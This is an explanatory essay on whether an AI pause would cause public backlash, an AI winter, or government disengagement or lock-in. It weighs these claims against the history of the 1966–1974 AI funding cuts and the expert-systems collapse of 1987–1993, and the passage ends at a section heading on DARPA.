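# Political side effects of an AI pause: public backlash, AI winter and the record of earlier technology slowdowns

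## The three predictions about what a pause would do

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to a defined part of AI development, usually the training of models more capable than today's. Its supporters want to give researchers time to learn how to control such systems and governments time to write rules for them. Some opponents think the danger is small, but others take it very seriously and expect a pause to make it worse.

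Some of these worried opponents are concerned about foreign rivals or the needs of safety research. Others predict that a pause would turn the public against safety measures, make investment in AI collapse, or let governments lose interest in a problem that seemed to have gone away. These predictions are about how people behave after a technology is slowed down, so we can compare them with what happened after earlier slowdowns.

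### What "pausing AI" has meant

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium, meaning a pause that a government, a funder or a scientific community declares. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, while developers worked with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits and liability for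 harm.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for a narrower pause than is commonly thought. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that existing products would stay on the market, most AI research would continue, and very few companies could train models at the scale the pause would cover.

Later in 2023 the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing among people who all thought AI dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could find nobody to defend a plain six-month halt, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the halt, so the laboratories would make up the lost ground in one jump when it ended,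 a problem known as compute overhang. Participants who still favoured a pause proposed other versions. Some wanted to start it just before dangerous systems arrived and make it slightly shorter than the lead over China. David Manheim wanted to stop until there was a regulator for the most capable systems. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which might gain a few decades.

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views, he would choose a global halt, backed by regulation, that also covered the most advanced chips and research into more efficient training. The halt would lift only when developers could show how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades paused or moving in small steps between pauses. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to the president of the AI company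 Anthropic, doubted that campaigning would produce such a halt. He expected a "partial pause" that applied in some countries but not others, or to large training runs but not chips.

Since then proposals have moved from requests towards legal limits. A 2025 statement from the same institute, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The prohibition would have no fixed end date. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* treats this as one version of a pause, because companies need data centres to build frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time). "Pause" can therefore mean either a half-year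 break in training at a few companies or an open-ended ban on building data centres. After the 2023 debate, Manheim thought that many opponents had argued against something supporters were not proposing.

The company leaders who asked for a slowdown in 2026 called it "pacing" rather than a pause. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take long enough over each model to make it safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The distinction is less clear in practice, since a company that waits before starting its next training run has paused that run. But it matters for the predictions because models keep improving under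 pacing, so investors can still expect progress and officials still have new developments to monitor.

### Backlash

Katja Grace (2026), in World Spirit Sock Puppet's *AI pause the case for ASAP*, lists the reasons she hears for pausing later and not now. One is that a pause might end with AI looking harmless after all, and the public might then turn against safety work of any kind, especially if the economy had suffered. Grace does not accept the argument. Taken apart, it needs four things to be true:

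1. The pause costs people something they notice, or it ends with no visible danger averted.
2. People blame the cost, or the false alarm, on those who asked for the pause.
3. The discredit spreads from the pause to other safety measures, such as compulsory testing.
4. It lasts until the next time someone has to ask for restraint.

If a pause worked, nothing would visibly happen, so from outside it would look the same as a pause that nobody needed. Karnofsky suggests that a partial pause might collapse if, for example, people felt that advocates had "cried wolf", and that faster progress and a fiercer international race might follow. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, expects the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research.

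Leicht's prediction doesn't require a pause to happen. He argues that moderate politicians who want to regulate AI can easily show they aren't hostile to growth by denouncing the pause, and he points out that Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman repudiated the data-centre bill within hours. This is good evidence of how senators position themselves, but weaker evidence that narrower safety laws will now be harder to pass, which is the part of the argument that would worry a safety advocate.

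Grace predicts the opposite. She thinks much of the public already hates AI but feels powerless because they have accepted that technological progress can't be stopped, and that seeing institutions stop it would lead people to join the opposition. She also thinks a pause would leave mechanisms in place for a second one. Karnofsky thought, with very low confidence, that an American moratorium with broad public support would probably do good even if weakly enforced at first, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was.

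Supporters of a pause also dispute that ordinary people would lose much. Pandemic lockdowns closed schools and kept families indoors, and many people came to resent them, whereas existing chatbots would work as before after a halt in training. The losses would fall on developers, their staff, suppliers and shareholders, and on people whom a better model would have helped, most of whom would never know it. This seems right for a short halt in training. It is less convincing for a halt of many years, when the forgone medicines start to add up, and it is wrong if the halt sets off a crash that reaches jobs and pensions. The prediction of a backlash therefore depends partly on the prediction of a financial collapse. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues against waiting. The losses might grow with delay, because the more work people hand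 over to AI, the more a halt takes from them.

"Backlash" can mean two things. A backlash against the pause is public or organised opposition to the restriction and to those who asked for it. A backlash against the technology is hostility to AI itself. A pause might increase that hostility by giving official support to people's fears, or ease it by giving worried people what they wanted. Evidence of one kind of backlash is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. In the 2023 debate, Holly Elmore urged activists to take their case to the public, arguing that people in most Western countries dislike AI and want to stop it. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how the same people would judge a pause after living through one. Leicht adds that much of the hostility concerns jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and that the lobbies behind those causes are larger than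 the safety lobby and would write the details of any law.

### AI winter

An AI winter, a term AI researchers adopted in the 1980s, is a period of years in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. The argument that a pause would cause one starts with investors paying for models that do not exist yet. A pause would leave them not knowing when those models, and the revenue from them, would arrive. A winter would follow only if investors sold instead of waiting, the cuts spread to chips, data centres and research jobs, and investors stayed away after the pause ended. To persuade someone who cares mainly about safety, the argument must also show that the collapse would make the world more dangerous, not just slow AI down.

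Leicht thinks the present arrangement is unusually fortunate because several private companies compete at the frontier, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a shortage of computing power keeps progress gradual. He argues that a ban on data centres would crash the AI market, and that the industry might then regroup in other countries and on worse terms. But his argument is about a halt in construction. During a six-month pause in training, existing data centres would still serve existing models to paying customers.

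The Future of Life Institute made the opposite forecast in 2023. Its letter promised a "long AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. Its FAQs cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, as a case in which stepping back built trust and later sped up progress. The worry about compute overhang also conflicts with the prediction of a winter. Belrose assumes that the price-performance of AI chips doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, it would increase 16-fold over a ten-year pause and 256-fold over twenty years, and developers could use the full gain on the day the pause ended. A critic cannot press both objections at full strength against the same pause, because an overhang builds up only if somebody keeps paying for better chips, and that spending stops in a winter.

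Belrose uses the word "winter" for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Researchers who could test ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models would drift into speculation, as Belrose thinks they did before 2020, when they had nothing like a general intelligence to study. This argument is weaker now that models are more capable. Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too limited to be worth studying for these risks. But he describes the models of 2026 as an almost endless source of insight and believes that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

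### Disengagement, catch-up and lock-in

The blog post *Is It Time for a Pause?* (2023), a response to the open letter, contains an early form of the third worry. It leaves open whether steps in the right direction that are too small to be sufficient help people grasp a problem together or mostly mislead them about what solving it will take. The full prediction is that officials, who pay attention to AI because startling new models keep appearing, would disengage during a pause. The new models would stop appearing, and everyone would have a reason to believe that somebody had dealt with the problem. Ministers and their staff would turn to other things, the rules would go unwritten, and training would resume under governments no better prepared than before. Karnofsky saw a similar risk in responsible scaling policies, which are companies' own promises to stop if their safeguards fall behind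 their models. Governments might treat those promises as enough, though he judged that risk fairly low.

An earlier version of this idea appears in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on environmental politics in which the American economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage issue-attention cycle. In the first, pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad and specialists are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can fix the problem if it tries. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, usually while the public is discovering another issue. In the final, post-problem stage, the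 issue gets little attention, though concern occasionally returns.

A pause would probably come during the stage of alarmed discovery, when one decisive act seems enough to solve the problem. If the prediction of disengagement is right, the pause satisfies the demand for action before a lasting solution is in place, and public concern starts to decline early. But Downs also noticed that the agencies and programmes a society creates at the height of its concern tend to keep working after the concern fades. That is the catch-up case, in which a government uses the slowdown to write rules, build agencies or gain expertise it lacked. Manheim's proposal builds in catch-up, because his pause ends when the regulator is ready. The Future of Life Institute hoped more loosely that a pause would channel political will, and noted within days that UNESCO was using the letter to press its member states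 on AI ethics. But UNESCO was reacting to a request for a pause, and no pause followed, so the example doesn't show what officials would do once one was in force.

Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. In "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause", as Astral Codex Ten recounts it, he pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulation so strict that it almost ended an activity, such as the building of nuclear plants in the United States. He thought AI was especially at risk because nobody knows how to prove a new system safe, so a pause that could be lifted only with such proof would be extended by default. This is lock-in, in which a temporary pause becomes a lasting ban or causes a lasting loss of capacity. Barnett expected such a pause either to break down, releasing years of accumulated computing power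 at once, or to need increasingly harsh international pressure to hold.

Manheim doubted that a restriction would survive once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant, though Barnett mostly persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Alexander thought any pause would have to end once AI could be trained on a laptop, but his own example of how effectively California has stopped people building houses suggests that restrictions can last. Disengagement and lock-in can have the same cause, since a government that has lost interest in AI may neglect both to prepare for it and to repeal a ban.

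### What earlier slowdowns can show

Both sides in this debate argue from history, which has enough precedents for anyone to find one that supports their view. The 2023 letter said society had already "hit pause" on human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. Barnett cited nuclear tests and nuclear power.

A fairer test needs cases chosen for reasons other than winning an argument. The two collapses in AI funding, in 1966–1974 and 1987–1993, are included because they show how the field loses money and how long the money takes to return, though neither began with a call to pause for safety. In other cases, scientists or governments deliberately held a technology back and left a record of what followed: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, nuclear testing, genetically modified crops in Europe,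 stem cells in the United States and nuclear power in Germany. The attempts to slow AI since 2023 most closely resemble a future pause but have had the least time to show results. The selection is biased because all these episodes are famous. Forgotten halts leave few documents, so the list probably underrepresents the kind of forgetting that the disengagement prediction describes.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She defends the practice, partly because researchers can also learn from a policy that succeeded with nuclear technology but would fail with AI. But she repeats warnings from historians whose work she reviewed that events can't be rerun without the decision in question, that each episode is a sample of one, and that the surviving record may be slanted. AI also differs from nuclear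 technology in its speed, the dominant role of private companies and the lack of agreement about its risk. A handful of cases can therefore refute a claim that pauses always, or never, end in a certain way. They can also show that the steps in a causal chain happened in order, or which step failed, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an outcome is.

In every case, it matters who imposed the slowdown and who lost by it. Whether scientists restrained themselves or a minister restrained them affects who takes the blame. A few large losers can organise, while many small ones often do not notice their losses. Whether the slowdown had an end date or a condition for ending directly affects lock-in. Funders may have left the field, moved their money abroad or waited. The public may have turned against the restriction or against the technology, and polls taken before the slowdown are better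 evidence of this than recollections gathered after it. The government may have caught up by writing rules under which work can resume, or lock-in may have left a prohibition that nobody has found worth the trouble of lifting.

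## The cuts to AI research of 1966 to 1974

The standard examples of AI losing its funding are three government cuts made between 1966 and 1974. American agencies stopped funding machine translation, Britain withdrew support from most of its university AI groups, and the US Defense Department ended its almost unconditional funding of a few large laboratories.

### The 1984 warning

The term "AI winter" came later, during a boom. By 1984 large companies were setting up AI departments, and the Defense Department had started a big research programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel discussion by describing a worst case, later printed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Within five years, the military programme would collapse because its autonomous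 vehicles didn't work, Japan's government would abandon its own computing project, and every start-up would fail. A backlash would leave researchers unable to get money for anything connected with AI, and they would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people already called this the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought that even a milder version was unlikely.

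His Yale colleague Roger Schank was more worried. He noticed that big companies were staffing their AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and he expected those groups to produce less than the companies hoped. He thought the companies' presidents would then complain to officials as senior as the Secretary of Defense, and that AI would fall out of favour in government.

On the panel, Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that disappointment would end funding. McDermott argued that even if customers were wrong about what AI could do, how much training its builders needed, how often projects succeeded or how often the finished systems made mistakes, they would learn more about the technology and keep paying for it. These statements don't fit a popular version of the story, which credits both men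 with warning that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research ended.

The panel also heard about public fear of AI. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had met people who worried that computers would take their jobs, invade their privacy and leave them powerless, and he urged researchers to take a position on these problems. But the backlash in Drew McDermott's scenario came from customers and funders who had not got what they expected, rather than from people who feared the technology or opposed a restriction on it.

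### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

During the Cold War, American agencies funded machine translation research because they wanted to read Soviet documents. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, also acting for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on this research. The academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins's history of the affair, *ALPAC* (1996), two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

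ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two possible reasons for public funding of research. The research could be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's work, or it could promise early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. The committee decided that most of the money had been spent for the second, practical reason, so it studied translation as a whole and asked whether machines would improve it.

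The committee found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee then compared human and machine translations, using a study in which people read different English versions of the same Russian documents. Readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower and 10 per cent less accurate than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. When a person had corrected the machine's output, readers were still 11 per cent slower and their comprehension was 13 per cent lower. In the earth sciences, corrections only narrowed the comprehension gap from 25 to 23 per cent.

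Corrected machine translation also had little advantage in price. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for it, compared with $40 for translation by its own staff and $33 by contractors. The service with 4,000 translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words. It guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, whereas the average document took 109 days in the Air Force's machine system, mostly because of editing and production.

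The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended funding aids for human translators, including computer-made glossaries, and linguistics as a science. Before publication, some people feared that anyone who read only the report would withdraw support from all computer research on language. Pierce therefore wrote a separate statement proposing $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres. The fear was reasonable. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards researchers kept quiet about an interest in machine translation, and that the report damaged American work on other languages while Europe and Japan made progress.

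ALPAC counted $19.8 million in federal support over about a decade, of which $11.9 million came from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12 or $13 million, because ALPAC's total includes foreign research, loosely related linguistics and, probably, a lot of computer equipment.

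Funding had begun to shrink before the committee reported. Nelson (1967), a journalist at *Science*, wrote that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and reducing their spending for four or five years. The Air Force's spending did not fall steadily. It was $1.5 million in 1959, about $600,000 a year in 1962 and 1963, $2 million in 1964 and $680,000 in 1965. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown University's project received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. After the report, work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins gives no annual totals after 1966, so how far spending fell is less clear than which projects closed. But Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, described the result as the "virtual elimination" of government support.

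Missed promises were the main cause of this cut. Even the director of Georgetown's project, who told Nelson that freely usable machine translation was four or five years away, admitted that exaggerated claims had turned people against the idea. A hostile review then turned the agencies' doubts into a lasting verdict. Some of its evidence was unfair. The committee compared general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration that translated a few carefully chosen sentences, and it paid little attention to satisfied users. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited machine translations because they arrived quickly, although one of the laboratory's managers said that "no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". A more favourable review might have kept more projects open, but perhaps not for long. Troike thought the review's conclusion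 was not strictly justified but the cut was timely, because existing programmes had largely exhausted what the computers and linguistics of the day allowed.

The agencies' mission had not changed. They still wanted to read Russian, and the committee told them that people could translate it better.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much of British university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for a personal review of AI. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), writes that the council wanted grounds to withdraw funding from Donald Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Other accounts emphasise quarrels inside Edinburgh's AI department. Lighthill's review judged the whole field, although in both explanations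 the council's concern was with Edinburgh.

Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation,** covered practical tasks such as reading printed characters, designing mechanical parts and guiding missiles.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system,** covered computer models of the brain and of behaviour.
- **B, the bridge,** covered the building of robots and other work that tried to connect practical automation with the study of the mind.

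He found some success in automation, but only on narrow tasks for which programmers had supplied a lot of detailed knowledge. He saw some value in the models of the brain and behaviour, but he considered the bridge a failure. Robots could not combine hand, eye and common sense as people do, and chess programs played no better than human amateurs. Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each step in a problem. A program that can solve a toy puzzle by searching through the possible moves will therefore run out of time on a realistic one. He wrote that discoveries in no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". He expected the bridge to disappear within 25 years, while automation became ordinary engineering and the brain models joined psychology and neurobiology.

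The council published the report in 1973 alongside comments from Stuart Sutherland, Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Michie. In May that year Lighthill debated Michie, the American AI pioneer John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC broadcast the debate. McCarthy later objected that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because they had not solved it.

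The government then ended support for AI research at most British universities. By the usual account, research continued only at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Edinburgh, which had prompted the council to order the review, therefore remained a centre for AI, while groups that had no part in the dispute lost their funding.

Lighthill's review mattered more than the review of American machine translation, where funders had already started to leave. He used AI researchers' missed promises as evidence. Haigh, drawing on work by the historian Jon Agar, adds that the researchers had made themselves vulnerable by blurring the line between particular techniques and general intelligence. This had let them present narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence, but it also meant that a critic could dismiss the whole programme by denying the connection.

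### Military relevance and DARPA

Haigh recounts that in the 1960s the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA) may have spent more on AI than all the world's other funders combined. Its money went mainly to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford University. The agency chose well-connected groups without formal competition and didn't require them to deliver anything in particular.

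The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, ended this arrangement by requiring DARPA to fund only research with a direct military purpose. Haigh attributes the restriction to growing worry during the Vietnam War that the armed forces had too much power over university research. The amendment's sponsors weren't objecting to AI. The National Science Foundation increasingly took over responsibility for basic research, and AI researchers who wanted DARPA's money had to show that their work would soon be useful to the military. The agency preferred projects with definite goals, such as autonomous tanks and systems for managing battles.

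The standard account dates the amendment to 1969 and says that AI funding was hard to get by 1974. Haigh dates the ban on research without a military purpose to 1973. The later date makes it easier to blame the law for the shortage. If the law changed in 1969, something else may have helped turn DARPA against AI over the next five years.

Missed promises are the most obvious explanation for the cuts. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that researchers had promised DARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in their next proposal. He said that people at the agency had talked of teaching some of the researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. This is one participant's memory, but a change in the law would not explain the annoyance with particular people that he describes. Critical reviews also contributed. Both Lighthill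 and a DARPA study group doubted that most AI research would produce anything useful in the foreseeable future.

DARPA's speech programme became the best-known example of this disappointment. In 1971 the agency began a five-year effort to build systems that could recognise speech from a limited vocabulary almost as fast as people spoke. According to the usual story, DARPA hoped pilots could give spoken commands to their aircraft, felt cheated when Carnegie Mellon's system understood English only if the words came in a particular order, and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974. But Carnegie Mellon and two other teams demonstrated systems when the programme reached its planned end in 1976. DARPA may have stopped one contract early, or the story may have the wrong date.

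HARPY, the Carnegie Mellon system that came closest to the original goals, met much of the specification, largely because its designers had built in information about which sentences a speaker might use. DARPA was right that the system could not do what the agency wanted, but it underestimated the value of the research. Commercial products later used techniques from it, and by 2001 the market for speech recognition was worth $4 billion.

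### Whether safety had anything to do with it

None of the histories of these cuts names fear of AI as a cause. ALPAC measured quality, speed and cost, and Lighthill asked whether the field had achieved what its researchers promised. The public did know the idea of a dangerous computer from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which featured a murderous one and on which the MIT researcher Marvin Minsky advised. Antiwar protests also forced Minsky's laboratory to work behind locked doors and barricades, but the protesters were objecting to the military.

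The Mansfield Amendment is the closest parallel to a pause, because politicians restricted research for reasons unrelated to whether it worked. It shows that a change in the rules can seriously hurt laboratories that depend on one funder. But the law restricted only what DARPA could buy, and researchers could still do the same work for any other funder. A pause on training frontier models, by contrast, would forbid an activity that investors still wanted to fund.

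The two reviews are a weaker parallel to a pause. Both concluded that funders should not expect the results they had been promised. People who call for a pause usually argue that AI is becoming too capable, which gives investors no reason to think the technology has failed. Investors might still sell because they don't want to wait, but impatience played little part in these cuts.

### Was there a first AI winter?

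The standard account treats these cuts together as the first AI winter, usually dated from 1974 to 1980. Haigh rejects this account. He argues that historians have relied too much on a few famous laboratories, whose members felt any cuts most and were also most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Most AI researchers worked elsewhere and had never received a large DARPA contract.

His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded an independent AI association in 1979. In Google's database of digitised books, use of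 the phrase "artificial intelligence" also grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. Its growth had stalled only in the mid-1960s, during what people usually call AI's golden age, and had recovered by 1970.

Haigh's next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), adds that seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977. It also reports that American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 a decade earlier. This might weaken his case, since AI could have grown simply because computing did. But the ACM's AI group grew more than fivefold between 1969 and 1978, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half.

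These figures measure interest in AI, which can grow while researchers lose grants. Haigh has no figures for total AI funding in the 1970s, and he accepts that the laboratories DARPA had favoured may have suffered. He also considers it unclear whether Lighthill's report had much effect outside Britain, since American science funding was changing at the same time for other reasons.

The 1970s were not an AI winter if a winter requires both funding and interest to fall sharply, because interest rose. The period is better described as several separate cuts, which were severe in machine translation and in Britain, and painful at a few American laboratories. The field kept growing after its most generous funder became much stricter, which weakens the AI winter prediction in one respect. This is less reassuring about the present, because training a frontier model takes enormous private investment.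 In the 1970s, AI had few commercial investors who could panic, and a researcher could continue with a university salary and a share of a computer.

### How long recovery took

Machine translation was the slowest field to regain its funding. Hutchins estimates that American government support took about two decades to recover. Research revived in the 1980s with new methods, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation*. Around 1990, a group at IBM published results from a system that relied purely on statistics instead of the hand-written grammatical rules used by earlier researchers. By then, according to Hutchins (2014), the Defense Department's research agency was again paying for translation research at American universities.

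For AI more generally, large-scale public funding returned in 1983, about ten years after Lighthill's report. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, and DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative. Both governments were reacting to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, announced in 1981. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford campaigned for American spending on the scale of the space shuttle programme, warning that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. The demand for military relevance remained, and DARPA met it by promising Congress direct military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

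AI researchers also had a new product to sell: expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These grew out of a shift in the 1970s from general methods of reasoning to ways of storing knowledge. The Digital Equipment Corporation said that its expert system for configuring computer orders, together with a related program, saved it more than $40 million a year. Some of the people who built the new industry had lived through the cuts. Peter Hart lost DARPA's support for a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, moved to expert systems, and helped found a company in 1983.

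Neural networks, which learn from examples and are the basis of today's frontier models, had a different history. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of the simplest networks, and neural network researchers had trouble finding major funding until the mid-1980s. Haigh found that the most widely used AI textbook of the late 1970s never mentioned the approach, and that the main rival textbook dismissed it in two sentences. Scientific opinion was enough, without any law against the research, to keep most of the money away for more than a decade.

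During the recovery, expert systems also attracted the private investors that AI had lacked in the 1970s, so companies as well as governments had money at risk when the expert systems market collapsed in 1987.

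## The expert-systems collapse of 1987 to 1993

An expert system imitates a specialist's judgement using a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, and the rules usually take the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The inference engine applies the rules, working either forwards from known facts to a conclusion or backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built several early examples, including MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections.

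Writing the rules took a long time. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it and went back to the experts for corrections. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the work behind MYCIN's 475 rules at twenty person-years. But the inference engine contained nothing medical, so the Stanford group could remove the medical rules and keep the rest as a "shell" for people in other fields to fill with their own rules. Start-ups hoped to sell shells as general products, much as Microsoft sold its operating system.

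### Why companies bought them

Human experts were scarce and expensive, and a company could copy a program to every office. The example in almost every textbook was XCON, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, one of the 1984 panellists, delivered it in 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the first version had only 480 rules but reportedly removed a long stage of review and testing and cut months from delivery times. DEC put the saving at more than $40 million a year, but some accounts give that sum as the total for six years.

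Most American developers wrote expert systems in Lisp, a programming language John McCarthy invented in 1958. Lisp stores information as lists, which suit rules and logical formulas. It also needs the computer to manage memory automatically, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Several companies therefore sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run the language efficiently. Two of them, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated, grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold Lisp machines.

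*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts the typical estimate of commercial investment in expert systems in 1985 at about $1 billion. Peter Hart, who had moved into the field after losing his robot project, remembered new companies forming at "what seemed like one a week". Much of the money went to large companies' own AI departments, so the market for the start-ups' products was smaller than the total suggests. A former industry analyst recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the expert-systems business never grew very large but attracted undue attention.

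### Public money and the fear of Japan

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside about $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which frightened the American and British governments into funding AI again. The project's planners wanted machines that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, used the Japanese project to argue for his own, the Strategic Computing Initiative. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman. He said he had used the argument unabashedly in private with members of Congress and had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for it. Congress approved the initiative in late 1983. The European research programme ESPRIT was also a response to foreign competition.

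DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research under its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993, but AI received only part of it. The planners drew the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make faster computers possible, the computers would run AI software, and the software would control a self-driving vehicle, assist a fighter pilot and help commanders manage battles. Annual funding for DARPA's AI research was due to rise from $14 million to $44 million. One observer saw a risk that the agency would have too few scientists to use the money.

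DARPA wanted expert systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 of them a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 a second. The new systems were to be built with general-purpose software that would work for any military task, and DARPA chose two young companies connected with Feigenbaum, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop it. They were the best candidates among about fifty proposals. Teknowledge had a good proposal but no track record, and IntelliCorp had started as a genetic engineering business.

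### The market fails

The hardware business failed first. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo could run Lisp well at a far lower price. These companies had many more customers than the small, specialist makers of Lisp machines, so they could improve their products faster. By the usual account, a Lisp machine industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in a year. The specialist firms lasted longer, but most of them, including Symbolics, had failed by the early 1990s.

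Companies that bought expert-system software to replace scarce experts had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems and their rules. Few companies could afford anything similar, especially since the boom had driven up specialists' wages. The systems were also brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers in cases their rules didn't cover. They could not learn, so people had to update them whenever products or procedures changed. Even an accurate program might save little time. Senator points out, for example, that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job.

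Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as disputed ideas in research laboratories, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both in the same period. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, which is good evidence that customers were rejecting expert systems in particular rather than ambitious software in general.

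Teknowledge and IntelliCorp struggled to sell empty expert-system shells, because customers wanted finished systems containing knowledge of their own industry and a shell left them with the most expensive part of the work. The general-purpose software for DARPA also proved too difficult, and Teknowledge's version arrived late and without many of the promised features. Teknowledge returned to consulting and customised software, merged with another firm in 1989 and left the stock market in 1993. IntelliCorp also went back to designing systems for individual customers. Both survived, but most of the start-ups that began alongside them had closed by the end of the century.

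### DARPA changes direction

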